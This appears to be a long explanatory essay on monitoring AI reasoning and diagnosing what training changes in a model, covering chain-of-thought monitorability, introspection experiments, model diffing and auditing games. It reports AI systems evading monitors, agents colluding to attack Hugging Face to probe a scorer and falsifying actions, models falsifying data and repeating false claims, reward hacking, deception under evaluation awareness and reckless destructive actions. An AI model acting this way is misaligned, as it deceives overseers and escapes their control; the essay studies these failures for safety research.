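OpenAI tests monitorability by having one model perform a task and another answer a question about what it did. The monitor might have to say whether a hint affected the answer, which method solved a maths problem, or whether a program cheated. The score depends on two rates, and in its simplest form it is

share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

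A monitor that catches 80% and clears 90% scores 0.72. One that flags everything catches every real case but scores 0.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares Astra, the company's flagship model, with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor could see only the chain of thought, mainly because Astra wrote less, and sometimes nothing. The gap mostly closed when Astra wrote more, but not in every test. In a set of health questions built around a patient's opinion, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent argument. However, Astra's final answers in that test mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did.

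OpenAI also found that Astra could do far more than earlier models without written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that the length of task it can complete this way may have grown about tenfold. In another test, researchers told models how to write their reasoning, for example entirely in lowercase. For chains of thought of about 1,000 tokens, Astra followed these instructions 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for the older GPT-5.5 Thinking. When told not to think about a factual question, Astra described sunlight crossing a wooden desk and then gave the right answer.

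OpenAI's *Safety overview* (3 September 2026) stated that Astra's monitorability had decreased. When instructed to avoid detection, Astra could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, though it didn't seem able to hide reasoning that a task required it to write. OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from such adversarial tests, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. But the chain of thought also became less informative in tests without those instructions, so the findings' reliance on adversarial tests is only partly reassuring.

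The company has not identified the cause. It is fairly confident that its grading did not put significant direct pressure on the reasoning. Control over the reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, and the company doesn't attribute the increase to changes in the model's design. Outside researchers have still worried about the design because Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers several times before producing a token. In the example above, this would allow more than ten steps per token. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs a forecasting organisation, called for an industry standard on monitorability.

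### What happens when training rewards the reasoning

Training can make a model's stated reasons diverge from its behaviour even if it rewards only the answer. According to Young, Yanda Chen and colleagues used reinforcement learning to teach models to exploit hints for reward, and the models mentioned those hints less than 2% of the time. The reward depended on the answer, so explaining where the answer came from earned a model no extra reward.

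Rewarding a model's written reasoning can make it less trustworthy. *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model solved simple equations while a monitor judged whether its written steps were sufficient. When researchers rewarded only correct solutions, both the model and the monitor did well. The researchers then added a reward for reasoning that the monitor judged insufficient. The model learned to get its reasoning rejected every time, partly by leaving out steps, and its average output fell from about 150 tokens to 100.

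The researchers also tried rewarding reasoning that carried information about the answer. In one run the model stopped trying to mislead the monitor, but in others it kept trying, with more difficulty. No developer would deliberately use the reward for rejected reasoning, but one who penalised suspicious thoughts would also reward any reasoning the monitor let through, whether or not the model's behaviour had improved.

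User ratings could have a similar effect without anyone grading the reasoning. In simulations by Williams and colleagues, chatbots learned to encourage harmful plans that some users wanted praised. If such a chatbot wrote a chain of thought first, training would favour any reasoning that led to the highly rated answer, including an argument that encouragement was best for the user. A monitor might then read a justification that seemed sincere but never mentioned ratings. This is a prediction based on how the training works, and researchers could check it by running hint tests before and after training on ratings.

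### Reasoning logs from the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, during a cybersecurity test. The agents were supposed to work in isolation but had found a way to exchange messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) analysed about 1,300 transcripts that included the raw chains of thought. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for the non-profit Redwood Research.

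The agents' reasoning suggests that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. Many had received impossible tasks and already had a way to produce the expected answer, but they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained it. From their actions alone, an investigator might have concluded that they wanted to steal the answers. The logs also show that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they expected it to help the group and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

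The agents' reasoning was surprisingly frank, perhaps because they didn't expect the scorer to read it. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" Wijk and colleagues don't know why the agents assumed this, but it was possibly because OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought. If so, the policy helped the investigation.

The investigators could not read most of the material themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, spending about $400,000 worth of computing credits over six days at OpenAI. Sol was also one of the models involved in the attack, and its analyses often took the point of view of the agent in the transcript. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent had been deceptive in giving a malicious code change a harmless-sounding description. Agents had also falsified actions in about 7% of the transcripts,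 though the cases the investigators found were small tests.

The stated motives could be incomplete, as the hint test shows. But an attack that took days and involved hundreds of agents required a lot of written planning, so the logs are better evidence than they would be for a multiple-choice answer. Within weeks, investigators had used them to form a plausible account of what the agents were trying to do. The investigation did not cover how training had produced this behaviour.

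### Explanations given afterwards

Once an answer is in the text, a model can produce any explanation that fits it. The final answer may also leave out reasons that appeared in the chain of thought. In a rough keyword count, Young found that about 87.5% of the chains of thought mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93% of its chains of thought and none of its final answers. Young calls this suppression, but the prompt asked the models to choose an option, not to explain it. Still, a person who saw only the answers would have missed most of the hint's influence.

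Models sometimes give false answers to direct questions. The safety organisation Apollo Research gave Astra a simulated research task, and Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. When the researchers asked follow-up questions, Astra sometimes repeated the false claims or failed to correct them, according to OpenAI's system card.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Claude Opus 4.1's reply and asked whether Claude had meant to say it. Claude normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also added activations for "bread" to Claude's earlier processing, Claude accepted the word as intentional. Its explanation therefore depended partly on earlier activations and not just on the visible text, but it was still wrong, because Lindsey had inserted the word.

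### Whether a model can report on its internal state

Lindsey's main experiment, which Anthropic first published in October 2025, tests such reports against a state the researcher created. To get a vector for bread, he took a model's activations for "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for requests about other words. He then told the model that he might insert a thought into its activations, added the vector while the model processed the conversation, and asked whether it noticed one.

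To succeed, the model had to say that it noticed an inserted thought before using the word for the concept, and then name the concept correctly. Otherwise it could have written about the concept first, bread for example, and inferred the insertion from its own text. Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time when the concept was inserted at the best layer and strength. Neither it nor the other commercial Claude models reported an inserted thought in any of 100 trials without an insertion.

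The failures were often strange. After Lindsey inserted the concept "ocean", Claude denied noticing a thought and added that the ocean remained calm. When he didn't explain the experiment and only asked whether Claude was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Even in successful trials, Claude described sensations that nobody could check and that Lindsey thinks it may have made up.

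The absence of false alarms is also less conclusive than it sounds, because a model with a true false-alarm rate of 3% would have about a 5% chance of producing none in 100 trials. If something unusual happened inside a model in one conversation out of 1,000, and the model detected it 20% of the time, a 3% false-alarm rate would produce about 150 false alarms for every real detection.

Other researchers have reproduced the effect in open-weight models. In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-235B detected inserted concepts at moderate rates with no false alarms under several versions of the prompt. A version of Gemma without post-training reported an inserted concept about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. OLMo-3.1-32B could distinguish the two cases only after preference training with DPO.

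The same paper traces part of the mechanism to features that respond to the disturbance and suppress later features that make the model say "no" by default. Training a model to refuse requests also seems to make it deny having thoughts. When the researchers removed the direction in activation space associated with refusal, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, but false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. The model both detected and correctly named the concept in only 24.1% of trials, and largely separate mechanisms handle the two tasks.

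That separation supports part of a critique by Lederman and Mahowald, who argue in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) that models can detect an anomaly but can't reliably identify it, and often guess a common word. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) accepts that models detect the insertion but questions whether this is introspection. A model might react to an irregularity and report it without representing it as part of its own state. Lindsey had acknowledged that he could not show such a representation directly.

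*Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) raises a simpler objection for small models. Inserting a concept made them more likely to answer "yes" when asked about an inserted thought, but it raised the probability of "yes" by as much for questions whose answer is obviously no, such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. The insertion had therefore just pushed the models towards "yes". Lindsey used a similar control with Opus 4.1 and found no such increase, so a push towards "yes" doesn't explain his result.

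Training can make detection much more reliable. *Can LLMs Introspect?* cites work by Rivera and Africa in which a model trained for the task detected 95.5% of insertions with no false alarms. But the model may have learned only to recognise this kind of disturbance, rather than to report on its states in general. When a user asks whether a chatbot praised their business plan because they sounded unsure, the question is about a cause that arose during normal processing. To check the chatbot's answer, researchers would still have to trace the cause or change the user's message and see whether the praise disappears.

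## Finding out what a training update changed

A model can't reliably explain what training did to it, but its developer still has the checkpoint from before the update and can run both versions on the same prompts to compare their answers or activations. The developer can also search the training data for the examples that caused a difference.

### Comparing answers

Developers usually run a new checkpoint through fixed tests and may try it on a small share of users. After release, they monitor how people use it. These checks work best for behaviour that developers have chosen to measure. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy when it updated GPT-4o. Cursor found that Composer was asking too many questions because it was tracking the rate of edits.

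Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested a way to find differences without deciding in advance what to look for. They gave two versions of a model the same 1,000 prompts from real conversations. Another language model described how each pair of answers differed, software grouped similar descriptions, and a language model turned each group into a hypothesis, such as "the new version uses more tables". The researchers then tried the hypotheses on 500 other prompts, where a judge model decided which answer showed the behaviour more strongly, if either did:

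frequency = pairs in which one answer shows the behaviour more / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the predicted version shows it more / pairs in which either does

If the judge finds a difference in 50 of the 500 pairs, and 45 of those differences are in the predicted direction, the frequency is 10% and the accuracy is 90%.

The researchers compared Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with a preview of a newer revision and found changes that Google had not documented. A manual check confirmed that the share of answers with tables had risen from 0.7% to 13.9%. The method also worked on a model that researchers had trained to give risky financial advice. The hypothesis that this model gave harmful advice applied to only 3.4% of pairs, but it was right for all of them.

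The method failed on a model trained to assume that the user was a woman. The model hardly ever expressed this assumption in its answers, so the method missed it. The method did find real side effects of the training, such as shorter answers.

Rare behaviour is hard to find for a similar reason. If a habit appears in a fraction *q* of conversations, the chance that *n* random conversations contain no example of it is (1 − *q*)ⁿ. If the habit appears once in 1,000 conversations, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of missing it. The developer would need about 3,000 conversations to reduce that chance to 5%, and might still dismiss a single example as an accident. A larger sample doesn't help if the prompts lack the cue that triggers the behaviour, as happened with the chatbots that Williams and colleagues trained to manipulate 2% of users.

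### Comparing activations

Model diffing usually means comparing the insides of two checkpoints. Wang and colleagues used it to study emergent misalignment, in which training on one kind of bad answer makes a model behave badly in general. They compared GPT-4o with copies they had trained on wrong advice or insecure code:

1. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the model's activations, which gave them 2.1 million features.
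2. They ran the original and the misaligned copies on 44 prompts and calculated how much the average activation of each feature had risen.
3. They took the 1,000 features with the largest increases and turned each one up in the original model. Ten of them were especially good at causing misaligned answers, and turning these down in the misaligned copies reduced such answers.
4. They looked at the texts that activated those ten features most strongly and gave each feature a label.

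The feature with the strongest effect responded to the speech of morally dubious characters, and to prompts that ask a chatbot to play a character in order to get around its rules. The researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several other features were related to sarcasm. This suggests why training on bad car advice could lead a model to recommend robbing a bank. The model learned many characters from its pretraining text, and imitating one who gives bad advice makes the training answers more likely. Training therefore strengthens that character, including its other habits.

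The toxic persona feature also gave an early warning of misalignment. It became noticeably more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the score on the misalignment test was still zero. Misaligned answers appeared only when 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks, even though that model passed the misalignment test.

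The researchers could reverse most of this misalignment by retraining the model on about 120 good examples. A model retrained on correct health advice lost most of its general misalignment, but it was still more likely to write insecure code, the habit that had caused the misalignment, than a model retrained on secure code.

A feature found in a model that is already misaligned may be a result of the training rather than the cause of the misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) addresses this problem by identifying the relevant directions before any harmful training. It also compares them with random directions, because pushing activations in almost any direction can disturb a model. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models, so the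 result isn't limited to OpenAI's. Turning up a single feature produced misaligned answers up to 62% of the time.

This is probably the best example of researchers explaining an unexpected effect of training well enough to predict and control it. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their task was relatively easy. They already knew about the behaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and were comparing models before and after a short, narrow round of training. When they ranked features using the training data instead of the 44 prompts, the toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A developer could have found them by reading the labels, but would have needed another way to find out what the features did.

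### Features shared by two models

A single autoencoder works for both checkpoints only if they still represent things in much the same way. After longer training, the new model may have features that the old autoencoder never learned. A crosscoder deals with this by learning one list of features from both models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model. The lengths of the two directions show which model a feature belongs to:

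share of feature *i* in model A = ‖*d*ᵢ in A‖ / (‖*d*ᵢ in A‖ + ‖*d*ᵢ in B‖)

If the lengths are 2 and 2, the share is 0.5 and the models use the feature equally. If they are 3 and 0, the share is 1 and the feature exists only in A.

A feature may seem new when it isn't. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) reports that many features that seemed to appear only after a model's chat training were artefacts of the crosscoder's sparsity penalty. Such a penalty can push a weak feature to zero, as in the earlier sparse autoencoder example, so a concept the old model used only slightly might be missing from its side of the list. When the researchers replaced the penalty with a limit on the number of active features, most of the apparently new features were real.

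Standard crosscoders also tend to miss real differences, because a shared feature helps rebuild both models' activations, while a new one helps with only one. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, therefore reserved some features for each model. In an artificial test with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of which belonged to only one model, their version found more of these 102 but usually also raised more false alarms. They think this is a good trade for safety work, since missing a danger is worse than checking a harmless feature. But there can be thousands of candidate features to check.

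On real models, researchers used a crosscoder to find a feature in Alibaba's Qwen3-8B that controlled censorship and agreement with the Chinese Communist Party, and one in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that made it refuse to reproduce copyrighted text. They had not specified either behavior in advance.

Jiralerspong and Bricken suggest that model diffing might have flagged GPT-4o's sycophancy before its release, but one of their own measurements gives some reason for doubt. They found a direction for sycophancy in Llama by another method and compared it with all 131,072 of the crosscoder's features. The closest had a similarity of only 0.38, where 1 would mean the same direction. They could still reproduce the behaviour in Qwen by combining several features, so the features did contain the information. But a developer reading the list of features might have seen only several vague clues, with no single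 feature for sycophancy.

### Persona vectors

If a developer already suspects flattery, a simpler method is available. A persona vector is a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to a character trait. Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced the method in 2025, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, explains that software can find the vector from nothing more than a description of the trait. It collects answers that show the trait and answers that don't, then subtracts one average from the other:

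*v* = average *h* with the trait − average *h* without it

The developer can add or subtract *v* to strengthen or weaken the trait, or monitor how far the activations move along it. They can also use it before training, by measuring how far the activations for the training answers lie in the direction of the trait:

projection = (*h* · *v*) / ‖*v*‖

In an invented example where each activation has only two numbers, the vector for flattery is (3, 4), which has length 5. The average activation for the training answers is (4, 2), so its projection onto the vector is (12 + 8)/5 = 4. The model's own answers to the same prompts average (1, 1), which gives a projection of 1.4. The training answers' projection is 2.6 higher, which suggests that training on them would make the model more flattering. The model's own answers are the baseline because training on answers it would have given anyway changes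 little.

With user ratings, the developer would instead compare answers that people liked with answers they didn't, since the model wrote both. The comparison takes far less computation than training a new checkpoint, and the developer could rank individual answers and inspect the worst.

The projection can still mislead, because praise for a good business plan and praise for a bad one may produce similar activations. The developer might then discard useful examples. The result is also only a rough forecast, since many rules fit the same rewards and the model may not learn the one that the vector measures. As with a probe, someone has to think of the trait before it can be measured.

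### Tracing behaviour to training examples

Developers can also work backwards from a behaviour to the data. Suppose *f* is the log-probability that the model calls a weak business plan brilliant. A training step on one example changes the weights by a small amount Δ*θ*, and its effect on *f* is approximately

change in *f* ≈ ∇*f* · Δ*θ*

Here ∇*f* lists how fast *f* changes as each weight increases. Suppose there are only two weights and ∇*f* is (2, 1). An example that changes the weights by (0.01, 0) raises *f* by about 0.02. If another changes them by (−0.01, 0.02), its two effects on *f* cancel out. The developer can estimate each example's effect on *f* at several checkpoints, add up the estimates for each example, and read the examples with the largest totals.

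This is an approximation, since the effect of an example depends on what the model has already learned. It also takes a lot of computation and memory, because each gradient contains as many numbers as the model has weights. More fundamentally, there may be no small group of examples that caused the change. If 10,000 people each gave a heart to a friendly goodbye, removing any one of those hearts would change almost nothing, even though together they caused the model's habit. The developer would have to group similar examples and estimate their joint influence.

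Influence estimates are therefore most useful for choosing what to test. The decisive test is to retrain the model without the suspect data, which may take days and a lot of computing power for a large model.

Vetter and colleagues traced misaligned behaviour to data by searching a million web documents, of the kind used in pretraining, for text connected with the features that caused it. They found recurring stories about villains and domination. A developer can learn from this where a persona may have come from, but not which ratings later strengthened it.

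### Blind tests of these methods

Researchers who already know what a model has learned can easily overrate a method that finds it. In an auditing game, researchers train a model to have a hidden behaviour, then ask people who don't know what the behaviour is to find it. In Anthropic's 2025 game, three of four teams discovered a model's hidden objective, which was to exploit its reward. In another game that year, teams that could only prompt the models could not tell which ones were deliberately underperforming on tests.

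A team can't play the same game twice, because it knows the answer after the first time. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI agent so that they could repeat the test many times. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 behaviours, such as deferring to users who are wrong or secretly favouring Russia's interests. Some copies learned the behaviour from example conversations, and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy not to admit the behaviour, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which made 56 models (14 × 2 × 2).

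The agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could make ten guesses per run, and a run succeeded if any of them was right.

| What the agent had in addition to ordinary chat | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Many automatically chosen texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Many automatically chosen prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
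| Many automatically chosen openings that the model's answer has to begin with | 51.6% |
| Summaries of test conversations from Petri, an auditing program | 30.9% |
| A vector that pushes the model towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools did not use the model's internals. Interpretability tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on models given the stronger training against confession. The agent succeeded only 22.2% of the time with the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and then received that stronger training.

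The agent was especially poor at finding deference to users through ordinary chat, identifying it in 17 of 64 runs. With Petri's summaries it succeeded in 41, probably because this behaviour often shows only over several turns. An auditor who isn't specifically looking for sycophancy can therefore easily miss it, as OpenAI's testers did.

Some failures came from the agent rather than the tool. One model cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing in the expected test results. The autoencoder found features for competitive programming problems, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and never tested for cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". A better agent than Haiku 4.5, which was not a frontier model even at the time of the test, might close some of this gap. On the other hand, the test was generous in allowing ten guesses per run, since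 a developer who received the same list would have to investigate up to nine false leads.

It is also unclear how well planted behaviours represent what models learn from feedback. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran models on random web text before and after narrow training, then subtracted one set of activations from the other for the first few words. The differences revealed the subject of the training, even though the text was unrelated to it. For a model trained on false facts about baking, they pointed to words about cooking. An agent with this information identified the general aim of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only chat with the model, and did over 30 times better on the details.

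The traces may be of limited use for auditing, because they mostly disappeared when the researchers mixed ordinary text into the training data. The researchers suspect that the traces come from overfitting to examples that are all about one subject. User ratings cover thousands of subjects and may push a model in several directions at once, so they may leave no such trace. Success rates from audits of planted behaviours could therefore be too optimistic for models trained on user ratings, even though the researchers trained some of the test models to hide those behaviours.

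### Interpretability before a release

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes with new models, provide the clearest public evidence of developers using these methods. According to Jiralerspong and Bricken, Anthropic used model diffing on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 to track how awareness of being tested developed during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, published in February, lists model diffing, attribution graphs, sparse autoencoder features and activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations).

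Developers have good reason to look inside a model that may be aware of being tested, because behavioural tests are much less informative if the model behaves well only when it recognises them. Anthropic suppresses the model's internal representations of being tested and runs the tests again. longform.social's *Claude Opus 4.7 System Card*, a secondhand summary, reports that doing this to Opus 4.7 increased deceptive behaviour by more than it had in earlier models. Fewer than 1% of the transcripts in the company's standard audit mentioned evaluation, so reading them would probably not have revealed the problem.

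According to the same summary, Anthropic wrote that the finding needed more work and released the model before fully resolving it. Suppressing part of a model's activations can disturb other behaviour, so the result doesn't prove that Opus 4.7 deceives people in normal use. Still, interpretability work raised a concern that the developer could not explain in the time available.

Anthropic has also used features to monitor a model during training. *Section 4b* of an online summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes an automated process that repeatedly sampled transcripts from post-training and checked them for features linked to reward hacking, deception, awareness of evaluation, and distress. This could help the company notice a change sooner, because it doesn't have to wait for a finished checkpoint. However, the process covers only concepts for which someone has found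 a feature.

Anthropic found that a later model, Mythos 5, sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goal. The company's interpretability analyses indicated that the model was "aware that these actions are transgressive" while it took them. "Aware" presumably means that the model represented the actions as wrong. This is useful to know because teaching a model that such actions are wrong won't help much if it already represents them that way. But the finding doesn't identify the part of training that led the model to act anyway.

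By July, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, it was presenting its analyses of the model's internals as a check on whether the rest of the alignment assessment was reliable. The summary of the model's *System Card* (2026) gives more prominence to behavioural audits and to monitoring of the model's use inside the company than to these analyses. It reports a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 stated an answer confidently despite being unsure, but does not give a cause.

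User data is one possible source of such changes. Anthropic trained Opus 4.6 partly on data from users who had opted in, but its summary of the findings doesn't separate the effects of this data from those of everything else. At least one company now uses interpretability as part of examining a model before release. The published findings mostly describe what a model represents at a particular moment, and tracing a change back to users would require further work.

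### Using interpretability during training

Goodfire, the start-up where Cammarata works, wants to use these tools earlier. Its *Intentionally designing the future of AI* proposes to examine what a model is about to learn from each example and let developers choose which parts to keep. In its illustration, a model trains on text that solves maths problems in the style of a pirate. The company compares each feature's direction with the direction in which training would push the activations. The comparison shows that the example would teach maths, pirate talk, and several other things, such as starting sentences with "So".

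The developer could then keep the maths and remove the pirate style. With user feedback, they could in principle keep what made an answer helpful and remove the goodbye at the end. Deleting the pirate direction from the update doesn't work, because the model learns another way to represent the same thing. Goodfire says other algorithms avoid this problem, though so far they can shape only relatively simple behaviours.

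Critics worry that using interpretability tools in training would ruin them as a check on the model. If training penalises a model whenever a detector finds deception, the model may learn to avoid the detector and go on deceiving. The same can happen when developers penalise suspicious thoughts in a chain of thought. Amodei's essay had proposed keeping interpretability as an independent test that isn't used in training.

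Goodfire acknowledges the tension and offers two replies. In its work on hallucinations, it used a probe to provide the reward but ran it on a frozen copy of the model, which training could not alter. It reports that the probe still detected hallucinations in the trained model after billions of tokens of reinforcement learning. It also suggests using lightweight tools during training and keeping different, more thorough ones for the final test.

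The experiment is encouraging, but it tested only one behaviour and comes from a company that sells interpretability. The second proposal works only if the tools fail in different ways. Most of the successful tools assume that concepts are directions in activation space, so a model that learned to evade one might evade several. Goodfire acknowledges this limit and calls its solutions hypothetical for now. Until someone has tested them at scale, a developer who trains against a detector has good reason to stop trusting that detector's results on the finished model.

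### How much of the mechanism developers need

Researchers disagree about how far this work has to go. Neel Nanda favours a pragmatic approach, which starts from a practical problem and uses the simplest method that solves it. His team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority, which fits this approach. He also helped start the project in which Kempf and colleagues compared answers. They found that a language model reading the answers did about as well as a method based on an autoencoder. The language model also gave more useful descriptions, reporting more tables where the autoencoder method reported more vertical bars and hyphens.

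The more ambitious aim is to explain a model's mechanisms completely enough to predict what it will do on any input. Its supporters can point out that every pragmatic method depends on a sample of prompts, a list of traits or a set of known features. A developer can use these methods to find problems, but not to show that none remain. The model that secretly assumed a female user is a small example. Comparing answers did not reveal the assumption, and Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals plausibly would have.

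Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional, compares language models to steam engines, which people used long before they understood how they worked. Efforts to understand the engines eventually led to thermodynamics. The comparison suggests that a useful theory of language models may also come later, but Ball is not confident that it will. In 2024 he wrote that neural networks might never be explainable in a way that satisfies human reason, though he now takes seriously the possibility that Cammarata has found an easier route.

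The comparison partly supports the pragmatists. An engineer who knew no thermodynamics could still measure an engine's pressure, fit a safety valve and find out which designs failed. Similarly, OpenAI could restore the old GPT-4o without knowing what had changed inside the new one, and Cursor could repair its reward rules by reading them. But an engine has only a few quantities to measure, and inspecting it doesn't change how it runs. A language model accepts an unlimited range of inputs, and the results for Opus 4.7 suggest that it may behave differently when it detects a test. A developer can therefore undo a bad update while knowing very little about the model's mechanisms, but would need to know much more to show that an update has no harmful effect in untested situations.
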